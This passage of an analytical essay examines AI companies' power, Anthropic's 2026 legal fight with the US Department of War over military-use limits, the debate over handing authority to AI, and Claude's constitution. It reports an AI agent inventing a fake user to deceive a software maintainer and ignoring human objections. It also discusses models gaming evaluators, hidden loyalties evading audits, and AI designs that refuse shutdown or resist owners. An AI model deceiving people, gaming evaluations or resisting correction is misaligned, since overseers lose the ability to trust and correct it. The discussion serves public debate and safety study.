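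Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, also accuses AI companies of acting without the public's consent despite claiming to respect democracy. But Torres calls the technology they release extremely dangerous, whereas O'Sullivan treats superintelligence as theoretical. A person can therefore object to the companies' power without dismissing their warnings. The lack of consent is worse if those warnings are sound.

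Anthropic's filing gives O'Sullivan some support. The company justifies the founders' special share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The mission is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's benefit, so the danger of AI has become part of the case for letting seven people outvote everyone else. But Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic plays down existential risk in the prospectus and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. If the warnings were mainly meant to attract money, Anthropic would probably stress them when selling shares.

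O'Sullivan's claim about regulation is weaker. One of his examples, a 2023 order by President Biden, put its strictest duties on developers of the most capable models, including a duty to share technical information with the government. In that case, fear of advanced AI led to more rules for the largest companies. Such rules could still help those companies by burdening smaller rivals, but the companies would not be escaping regulation. Some warnings also come from people who would not profit from them, such as researchers at MIRI, who want to stop the companies from building superintelligence at all. An AI executive's warning may serve his interests and still be true, so the evidence for the danger has to be judged separately from his motives.

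Altman himself made a similar criticism in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, saying he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. Wheatley reports that Altman also worries that AI could escape human control, but thinks this fear could help bring about rule by a few, because frightened people might give up a lot of liberty for safety. Altman said the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future".

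Wheatley takes this as a thinly veiled reference to Dario Amodei, who has called for more regulation. Altman has a commercial reason to portray his rival's caution as a threat to freedom, and OpenAI keeps its own most powerful models closed. But his argument doesn't depend on his motives. People who believe that only a few can be trusted with a dangerous technology have a reason to keep it from everyone else. The argument also applies to OpenAI, since neither company's customers can vote for its directors.

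Others argue that AI leaders are weaker than the industrialists of the past and answer to markets and governments. At its height, Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil, more than twice Anthropic's share of business spending on language models. In 1892 Andrew Carnegie's steel company sent about 300 armed private agents against strikers at its Homestead works. No AI executive has a comparable monopoly or a private armed force. The US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911, which suggests that a determined government can break up even a company far more dominant than today's AI companies.

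The comparison is less reassuring on personal wealth. Mother Jones put Musk's fortune at $830 billion in March 2026. That is more than 2.5% of what the United States produces in a year, slightly above the share commonly estimated for John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, at his peak. Musk made most of it from rockets and cars, but he can spend it on AI. The industrialists also needed tens of thousands of workers to run their mills and refineries, while an AI company may eventually need very few.

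Markets and governments do restrain these companies, though sometimes slowly. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. Outside pressure had more effect. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A payment years later can compensate for some harms, but it would be no remedy if a company had used the time to put itself beyond the reach of courts. Governments can also act much faster when they want something from a company, as the US Department of War did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use.

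## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over military use

In early 2026 the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply chain risk, a term normally reserved for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. One court struck down most of these measures and another upheld the rest, so Anthropic has kept its limits but lost the department's business.

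### The terms each side wanted

The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

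These limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

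Amodei objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, an objection that better models could remove. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that gets stronger as models improve.

### The ultimatum and what followed

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic made no comparable threat, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 26 February Amodei said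 publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military and some others. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and Veterans Affairs began cutting off Claude.

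The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Claude. Lin dates this order to 5 March and the appeals court to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The department also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

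Removing Claude proved difficult after its removal was announced. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited reports in March that the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

### Why the courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two different laws. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

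| Measure | What it did | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Same as above |
| Designation of 3 March under an older procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Same as above |
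| Designation of 3 March under the Supply Chain Security Act | Removes Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it on 8 April and upheld it, 2-1, on 25 September |

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that the company can't access a model after delivering it, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government then argued instead that a future model might contain hidden changes, while conceding that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's AI. Its only remaining reason was distrust of Anthropic, which Lin attributed mainly to the company's public statements.

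It is reasonable to worry about hidden changes, because Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the department's tests could miss them. But this is a reason to inspect every supplier's models, since switching suppliers wouldn't solve the problem.

Lin also thought it inconsistent to call a company a threat only days after proposing to treat it as essential. This argument is less convincing, because a department has the most reason to worry about a supplier it can't easily do without. The email of 4 March is harder to explain, because Michael was close to signing a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

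The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes their view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic says it trains restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that it would add others to block uses the department considered authorised. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

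The two rulings are mostly compatible, because the older law concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the newer one also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* explains that the majority took "manipulate" to include simply arranging or controlling how a product works. Under that reading, the law could apply to any AI company, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

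On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

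Civilian agencies could therefore use Anthropic's products at the end of November, but the Department of War still excluded them. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account and hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude in Iran.

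### What OpenAI agreed to

Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

In a memo to his staff that soon leaked, Amodei described the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the department of lying about it. An angry memo from a competitor is weak evidence of what the contract contains, and Hegseth's January instruction is stronger evidence. If officials followed it, OpenAI's contract allows any lawful use, whereas Anthropic's prohibited some.

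A safety layer could still make a difference if it is software or training that makes the model refuse certain requests. In practice, it might restrict the department more than Anthropic's terms did, because Anthropic had no way to enforce them. But it would offer little protection if the department could have it removed. The two companies' terms differ in substance if OpenAI's contract gives the department the final say over legal uses that OpenAI objects to. Only the contract's full text could settle whether it does.

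### Who should decide

The government's best argument is that the president and Congress, unlike Amodei, were elected and answer for how the country fights. An army buys from many companies, and if each could add its own conditions, a commander would not know which tools would be available for which operation. In a court statement, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the leaders wanted any wider role in operations, but having to call them during an attack would still be a serious burden.

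The next company to restrict military use might also have worse values than Anthropic. For instance, an owner with factories in China might forbid the use of his models to defend Taiwan. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over how the military lawfully uses it.

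Anthropic's best argument is that limiting AI to "lawful" uses protects people only if the law has kept up with the technology. Watching someone used to take many hours of human work, which limited how many people a government could watch. AI can remove that limit without any legislature voting to do so. The department's own lawyers also make the first judgment about what is legal, often in secret. And Anthropic was refusing to help, as Arendt's soldiers and officials could, which is different from having the power to command. It was not trying to stop the department from buying AI elsewhere.

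These arguments conflict less than the two sides suggested. The government's argument justifies choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, but not barring Anthropic from selling software to the Treasury. Anthropic's argument justifies turning down a contract, but it wouldn't justify secretly altering a model after the army had come to depend on it. The hardest case is Hegseth's threat, never carried out, to force the company to supply Claude for uses it had refused.

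Even if the department wins on surveillance, courts, Congress and voters can still check it. But people under secret surveillance may never learn they have a reason to sue, and judges are cautious in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Voters punished the president's party in November's midterm elections, but over the war in Iran, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Hands Millions to Scandal-Hit Firm*. Hegseth survived an attempt to impeach him over his handling of the war.

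If Anthropic gets its way, its customers, rivals and the government can still stop dealing with it, but the public has no vote over the founders and trustees who control it. The lack of a public vote matters little while the department can buy similar AI from someone else, because Anthropic wins only the right not to take part. It would matter a great deal if one company's AI were so far ahead that no army could do without it. That company's terms would then work much like laws, and Hegseth's complaint about a veto would be fair.

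### How much power Anthropic's skill gave it

Anthropic's technical advantage gave it some leverage. The government kept using Claude in a war after declaring it a risk. In April, a few weeks after the ban, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's Mythos model. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports.

But the company had no way to retaliate when the government acted. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the measures remained in place. Its protection came from a judge rather than from its models. Technical skill made Anthropic worth courting and threatening, but gave it far less control than Kaczynski expected a tiny elite to have.

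Anthropic's refusal also had limited effect because the department could replace the company. The refusal delayed the department and started a public argument, but it could not prevent either of the uses Anthropic had refused. AI companies are in much the same position as the officers in Singh's theory of coups. A company that expects its rivals to sign loses money by refusing and changes little. If all the leading companies had refused the same two uses, the department would have had to compromise, build its own models or ask Congress for a law.

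Some of the rivals' employees supported Anthropic. In California, 38 people from major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a similar brief in Washington. Such support for a competitor was unusual, but it put far less pressure on OpenAI than its staff's threat to leave in November 2023.

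Congress had the most authority to settle the matter but did little with it. It had written both laws that Hegseth used, and one required him to explain himself to its committees. His letters didn't describe any less drastic measures he had considered. The courts decided only how the government may treat a supplier that objects. Congress could decide, for every company at once, whether the military may use AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without a human decision.

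### A warning or a failed negotiation

Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot. The best reason to call it that is the threat to use the Defense Production Act, because using it would have let a government take control of a leading AI system by decree, without having to build or steal one. The dispute fell well short of what they call extreme concentration, since the threat was not carried out and the department's decision could still be challenged.

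One can also read the case as a failed negotiation in which the institutions worked. The department and Anthropic disagreed, and the department turned to other suppliers. When the government also tried to punish Anthropic, a judge blocked it within a month. Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, the largest sum any company had raised in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

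Thayer's think tank sees Anthropic as the danger. In November it urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the threat from advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). An AI company that warns that its products could be dangerous also gives the state a reason to want control of them.

The reassuring reading is right about the outcome for Anthropic, but the company was unusually well placed to resist. It could afford two lawsuits at once, and most of its income did not come from government contracts. A smaller company that depended on those contracts might have signed on 27 February, and the public might never have learned that it had objected. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next secretary who makes such a threat will not need to show that the company intended harm.

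## The dispute over handing authority to AI on purpose

Anthropic fought the Department of War over which people should control its AI. In November 2026 it faced a different accusation, that some of its staff expected people to give up control to AI and thought this could be right. Such a handover would be deliberate, unlike gradual disempowerment, and people would have permitted it, unlike an AI takeover.

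### How the argument became public

On 22 October Dean Ball, the head of OpenAI's strategic futures team, gave a lecture at Harvard opposing what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thought people in the industry accepted this because it seemed inevitable, whether or not they thought it was good.

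On 11 November the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a conversation with someone who builds AI at a big company. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so her essay is better evidence that some AI developers hold this view than of how common it is.

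Sam Altman rejected the idea the same month at *The New York Times*' DealBook Summit, calling a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, though the proof has not yet been verified. Wang went further than Altman. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he wanted the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable and thought a good outcome probably required all the companies to leave their "default path".

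None of these critics named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) did in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report published on 25 November. Dario Amodei wrote in reply the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea".

### What is known about views inside Anthropic

Unnamed sources told Mills that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. "Some employees" could mean a dozen researchers or half the company. Unnamed sources also said that top executives elsewhere were pushing back. Mowshowitz takes this to be largely a coded reference to something OpenAI often says.

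The public evidence is easier to check, but it is less informative about the staff. A slide that emerged in a lawsuit described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz dates it to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. Amodei told *The New York Times* in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific projects and give orders to the humans working on them. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

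Amodei's denial and the Axios report can both be true, because he described his own view and Mills's sources described the views of Anthropic employees. Axios told Newsweek it stood by its reporting. Anthropic had listed on the stock market six days earlier, so it had good reason to deny the story whatever its leaders believed. Stronger evidence comes from Mowshowitz, who looked for earlier statements that contradicted the denial and found nothing closer than the 2023 slide. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, has also disavowed the idea.

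The best reason for doubt is a passage in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It sketches a possible economy in which superintelligent systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Deciding who gets what is one of a government's main jobs. But Amodei offered this economy as one possibility and added that the systems' judgments could derive from human values. The essay also has a long section on using AI to help citizens find common ground, which makes sense only if citizens still make the decisions.

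### Forms of handover

People who favour a handover want humanity to survive and do well, but they would entrust its direction to AI. Teslo distinguishes them from successionists, who would accept or even welcome the end of humanity if something better replaced it. Her main example is an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls humans "a bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Teslo doesn't think successionism is common.

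Scott Alexander draws the same line in *Against Against Handover*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, because he favours some kind of handover and objects to critics who treat him as a successionist. He ranks five versions from weakest to strongest. He calls the weakest "Kemalist AI", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. For decades the Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic, and it removed several governments that it thought had betrayed him. Similarly, AI would leave governing to people but stop any of them from becoming a tyrant.

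Alexander calls the strongest version "God". People would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo reads him as favouring this version.

Those who want AI to govern also disagree about whose values it should apply. An essay in Forethought's newsletter contrasts AI that roughly reflects what people believe today with AI that works out for itself what is right and acts on it, even when that departs far from current practice. The essay favors the second kind because of the risk that AI could make the moral beliefs of the 21st century permanent. If the beliefs of 1700 had been made permanent, slavery might still be legal in much of the world. But if an AI reached a correct moral conclusion that nobody understood, the people it governed would struggle to tell it from an AI that had gone wrong.

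Teslo complains that it is hard to find out what this would look like in practice. She considers *AI 2040*, from a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, the most concrete account. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a wish list, with a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good choices. Even with those choices, the story depends on the United States and China first agreeing to regulate AI together. The group does not expect a good handover to result from companies simply carrying on as they are.

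### The case for handing over

Alexander argues that a state is a service provider that supplies public order, coordination and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, a city would use robots, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators or the president, who is supposed to be a public servant. He suspects that people resist the idea because they want a leader of their own kind, which he considers more nationalist than liberal.

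Mills's sources make a similar argument from self-driving cars. Once the statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. If AI could also prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person, more people would die if humans refused to let it decide.

The analogy with cars works best when people agree on the goal. Nearly everybody wants fewer crashes, so counting crashes can settle which driver is better. Voters disagree about what a government should aim for, and no statistic can show that an AI has chosen the right balance between lower taxes and better hospitals. An AI could still be better at achieving the goals voters chose, but the voters would then have kept the choice of goals for themselves.

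Alexander's second argument is that people would be more dangerous rulers than aligned AI. Like Forethought, he expects a coup to become much easier once AI replaces workers and soldiers. He adds that very advanced technology could make the new rulers' power permanent, so the defenders of freedom would have to defeat every attempt.

The strength of this argument depends on the yearly risk. If the chance of a permanent dictatorship were a constant 1% a year, the cumulative chance would pass 50% after 69 years. At 0.1% a year, it would still be below 7% by then. Safeguards could reduce the yearly risk over time, but the example shows why someone who thinks about centuries might reject a level of danger that seems tolerable over one presidential term.

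The remaining argument is that people won't be able to keep control even if they want to. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, the text of his lecture, Ball describes much the same competitive pressure as Kulveit and colleagues. He says managers who only slow their company's AI down have a strong incentive to give up control of it. Mowshowitz quotes a related point from an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", that opposing a handover in principle is easy, but the organisations that handed more over to machines have done best for decades.

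This pressure shows at most that people will lose control anyway, not that handing it over would be good. If they are going to lose it, they might do better to choose the terms while they still can. The builder Teslo met seems to have reasoned this way.

Ball rejects the prediction, citing employment. He says believers in the silent consensus would probably have expected far more joblessness than there is if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago. That is a fair criticism of past forecasts of how fast change would come. It is less relevant to what would happen once AI no longer needed human help at all, and Ball admits that he may be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people, he says, many foundations of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

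### The case against

In the post that NDTV Profit reprints, Amodei compares handing authority to AI to autocracy. He notes that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it governs better, faster or more decisively than democracy. He doubts this, but argues that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He says this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

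The comparison answers the claim that AI would decide better, because the objection holds even if the claim is true. It also shows a weakness in Alexander's picture of the state as a service provider. A city can replace rubbish collectors it is unhappy with, and an AI that people could dismiss at the next election would be a service provider in the same sense. But in Alexander's strongest version, the AI would choose its own direction for humanity.

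Amodei's argument is less effective against people who would hand authority to AI because they fear tyrants. If the realistic alternative to rule by AI were a dictator whom nobody could remove, people would lose self-determination either way, and it might make sense to choose whichever would rule better. Anyone who still rejects handover has to believe that people can prevent both.

People might also consent to a handover. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play, since the people now discussing the idea mostly work for a few companies in one city. A referendum could answer part of that objection. But it would bind people who voted against the handover and people not yet born, and none of them could reverse the decision.

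The columnist Ezra Klein illustrates how much that matters in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian reprint of his *New York Times* article. He imagines a red button that would make China the world's unrivalled superpower. In return, Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work, but they could never get their power back. He asks whether Americans would press it. Alexander could reply that the example relies on national rivalry, the feeling he distrusts, and that an aligned AI would have no rival interests. But even without the rivalry, the handover would be permanent, and an American who trusted China completely today might still hesitate to trust it forever.

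Permanence matters more if nobody can check the AI's values, and Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Current evidence supports her. Auditors have struggled to find secret loyalties in small models by questioning them, and Christiano warns that systems already adjust their behavior to what they think an evaluator wants. Better methods may come, but an AI that wanted absolute power would have every reason to pass a test of whether it deserved it.

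### Where a task ends and government begins

Amodei accuses his critics of confusing government by AI with the automation of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He supports a good deal of automation, but he would slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, and he thinks researchers should be careful about trusting AI to do alignment research. He also expects people to keep some activities for themselves because they enjoy them.

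The distinction is clear for a car, but many government decisions are also tasks. A finance ministry could ask an AI to forecast revenue, then to draft a budget, then to adjust benefits each month without waiting for approval. Each step looks like automation, but by the end the AI is deciding how much money poor families receive. The AI is performing a task rather than governing only if somebody who answers to the public can overrule it, understands its work well enough to know when to do so, and could replace it.

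The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that people will lose the understanding first. Within 5 to 20 years, he says, nobody may be able to follow what is happening in finance, politics or science. Ministers could then still have the right to overrule the AI but no sensible basis for using it.

Letting AI build its own successors is the hardest case, because the engineering also shapes the successors' values, which would affect every decision people later delegated to them. Amodei repeated in his post that Anthropic doesn't think Claude could safely develop successive generations of leading models by itself, without anyone properly supervising or understanding the work. Yet Mowshowitz reports in *AI #193* that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Apollo Research, which studies deception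 in AI systems, wants companies to report to the government how much of this work they have automated. Without such reports, outsiders might not learn that AI had taken over the work until after people had stopped supervising it.

### What the public thinks

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. A slim majority of the Europeans, 51%, supported the idea. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of the British and 60% of the Americans opposed it.

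The national figures are rough because the survey averaged only about 250 people per country. It was also conducted before ChatGPT came out, and it asked about giving AI only some of the seats in a parliament, which is much closer to Alexander's weaker versions than to "God". The answers may mostly reflect how little people think of their politicians, but they do suggest that many Europeans didn't find the idea outrageous.

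The American surveys that Castro cites were about other AI issues. In one by Reuters and Ipsos, 57% opposed the construction of a data centre in their community, and later polling found broad support for more oversight of AI. Someone could hold both views and still prefer an AI to their senator, so we can't infer from these results how Americans would vote on a handover.

### Whether anyone has an alternative

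Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover, but he thinks the companies that reject it have no good alternative. Every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence at all, either involves something worse or would soon fail. He believes most AI companies and their leaders know how unwelcome a handover would be, and that they talk about democracy in the hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details. In *AI #195*, he invited any AI company with a better plan to tell him.

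Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has outlined a plan in which people would use AI to monitor AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to keep them from endangering the world. Barak says that on the present path the plan will fail and people will quickly lose control. It would need a limit on the rate of AI progress, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one.

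Similarly, neither Altman nor Wang has explained how people would direct systems far more capable than themselves. Amodei says some AI executives repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without building their products any differently. The phrase also leaves unclear which people would have control. At Meta, where Wang works, one shareholder can outvote all the others, for example.

Rejecting rule by AI does not by itself give power to the public. *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, an article in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, makes this argument against Ball. It says his way of keeping humans in charge would include limiting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, which would create a government-run monopoly that benefits hardly anyone. Ball's lecture asked people to use AI to expand their own abilities, and the article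 questions who would be allowed to do so. This is a student critic's reading of a lecture and may be unfair to him.

Mowshowitz is right that the companies lack a plan for keeping control of superintelligence, but they could wait instead of either handing over authority or never building it. People can hand over authority later but may never be able to take it back. Waiting is also risky if Alexander is right about tyrants. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI put in charge today would have bad values, and a 1% chance each year that somebody seizes permanent power. A ten-year delay would carry about a 10% risk of dictatorship, but it would still be worthwhile if research in those years cut the 30% to below roughly 23%. Someone who thought a coup more likely, or alignment research hopeless, would reach a different answer. The calculation also assumes that governments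 can make companies wait, and Barak's plan doesn't provide a way to do that either.

### Machines that obey and machines that refuse

Companies already have to deal with a design problem that underlies the public dispute. An AI that always obeys its owner will also help the owner seize power, but one that refuses orders it judges wrong has begun to hold power itself, because its judgment now decides what happens. Alexander thinks the problem is hardest to avoid in an army, whose AI systems have to take orders from someone.

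Some people want AI models to be able to refuse orders on ethical grounds. Reason's libertarian article *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues that developers should build ethics into AI models because people can't rely on regulation or government control to protect liberty. It compares this to encryption, which protects people's messages whether or not the government keeps its promises. In the same article, Emil Michael of the Department of War objected to depending on a provider "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation".

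The comparison with encryption is imperfect because encryption works the same way for everybody and makes no judgments, while a model that refuses to help with unjust orders has to judge which orders are unjust. Its developer has shaped how it makes that judgment. Refusal therefore moves some power from the person giving orders to the company that trained the model and to the model itself.

A middle course is to let an AI refuse but forbid it to resist. The table compares this with the two simpler designs.

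| Design | The owner orders it to help with a coup | The owner orders it to shut down | Who could abuse the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | It helps | It shuts down | The owner |
| Acts on its own judgment | It refuses and may try to stop the owner | It may refuse | The AI |
| May refuse but never resists | It refuses | It shuts down | An owner who can retrain or replace it |

### Claude's constitution

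Anthropic has chosen something close to the last design. In January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and priorities it tries to train into the model. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Like Arendt and Forethought, it argues that such attempts have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and employees. Those people could refuse, and Claude's refusal should preserve that check when AI does their work. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the person to account, and whether the action is open or depends on secrecy.

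The constitution also tells Claude not to undermine human oversight while people are still learning how far they can trust AI. Claude may object and decline to take part, but it may not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, escape, or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic gives this rule priority over Claude's own ethical judgment because training may have made that judgment faulty without anyone noticing. Anthropic accepts that Claude will therefore sometimes submit when resisting would have been right.

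The document is more open to a handover than Amodei's post. Anthropic expects to let AI act more independently as trust grows. It considers giving AI irrevocable, high-stakes power a much bigger step, one that calls for extreme caution and that it wants to avoid for now. This leaves a later handover possible, so an employee who expected AI to govern one day, once people could verify its values, could agree with the whole document.

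Claude's constitution has a rule about refusing and a rule about not resisting, and the two conflict when the would-be tyrant controls the training. Claude should refuse to help an Anthropic executive seize power, but it should not stop that executive from retraining it until it agrees. If someone has stolen Claude or is training it without authority, the constitution tells it to withdraw its help and become passive, but still not to fight back. Claude's refusal is therefore a safeguard only as long as other people at Anthropic can stop the retraining, and they will have less influence if AI has taken over most of their work. A model that fought back would close this gap, but it would also fight developers it wrongly believed were tyrants.

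Another difficulty is that 10,000 machines running on the same model will probably all obey a doubtful order or all refuse it. A single error of judgment could then stop an army during a legitimate war, or send it out to support a coup. With 10,000 soldiers, each person decides separately, so a few mistaken refusals change little. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, would restore some of that variety, provided their models had not all learned the same mistake.

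Refusing to help also doesn't stop a coup that uses a different AI. Alexander's guardian would have to intervene against a tyrant, which the constitution forbids Claude to do on its own initiative. Turkey's experience suggests why Anthropic might prefer this rule. In 1960 and 1980, military officers who saw themselves as guardians of the republic removed the elected government and ruled the country themselves.

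The constitution can't guarantee that training works, either. The Claude agent that invented a fake user to deceive a software maintainer ignored human objections in a test with much lower stakes than a coup. The constitution also covers the Claude models that Anthropic offers to the general public, but doesn't fully fit some specialised models the company trains. An army that wanted fewer refusals would presumably ask for a specialised model.

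## Policies that reduce one danger and raise the other

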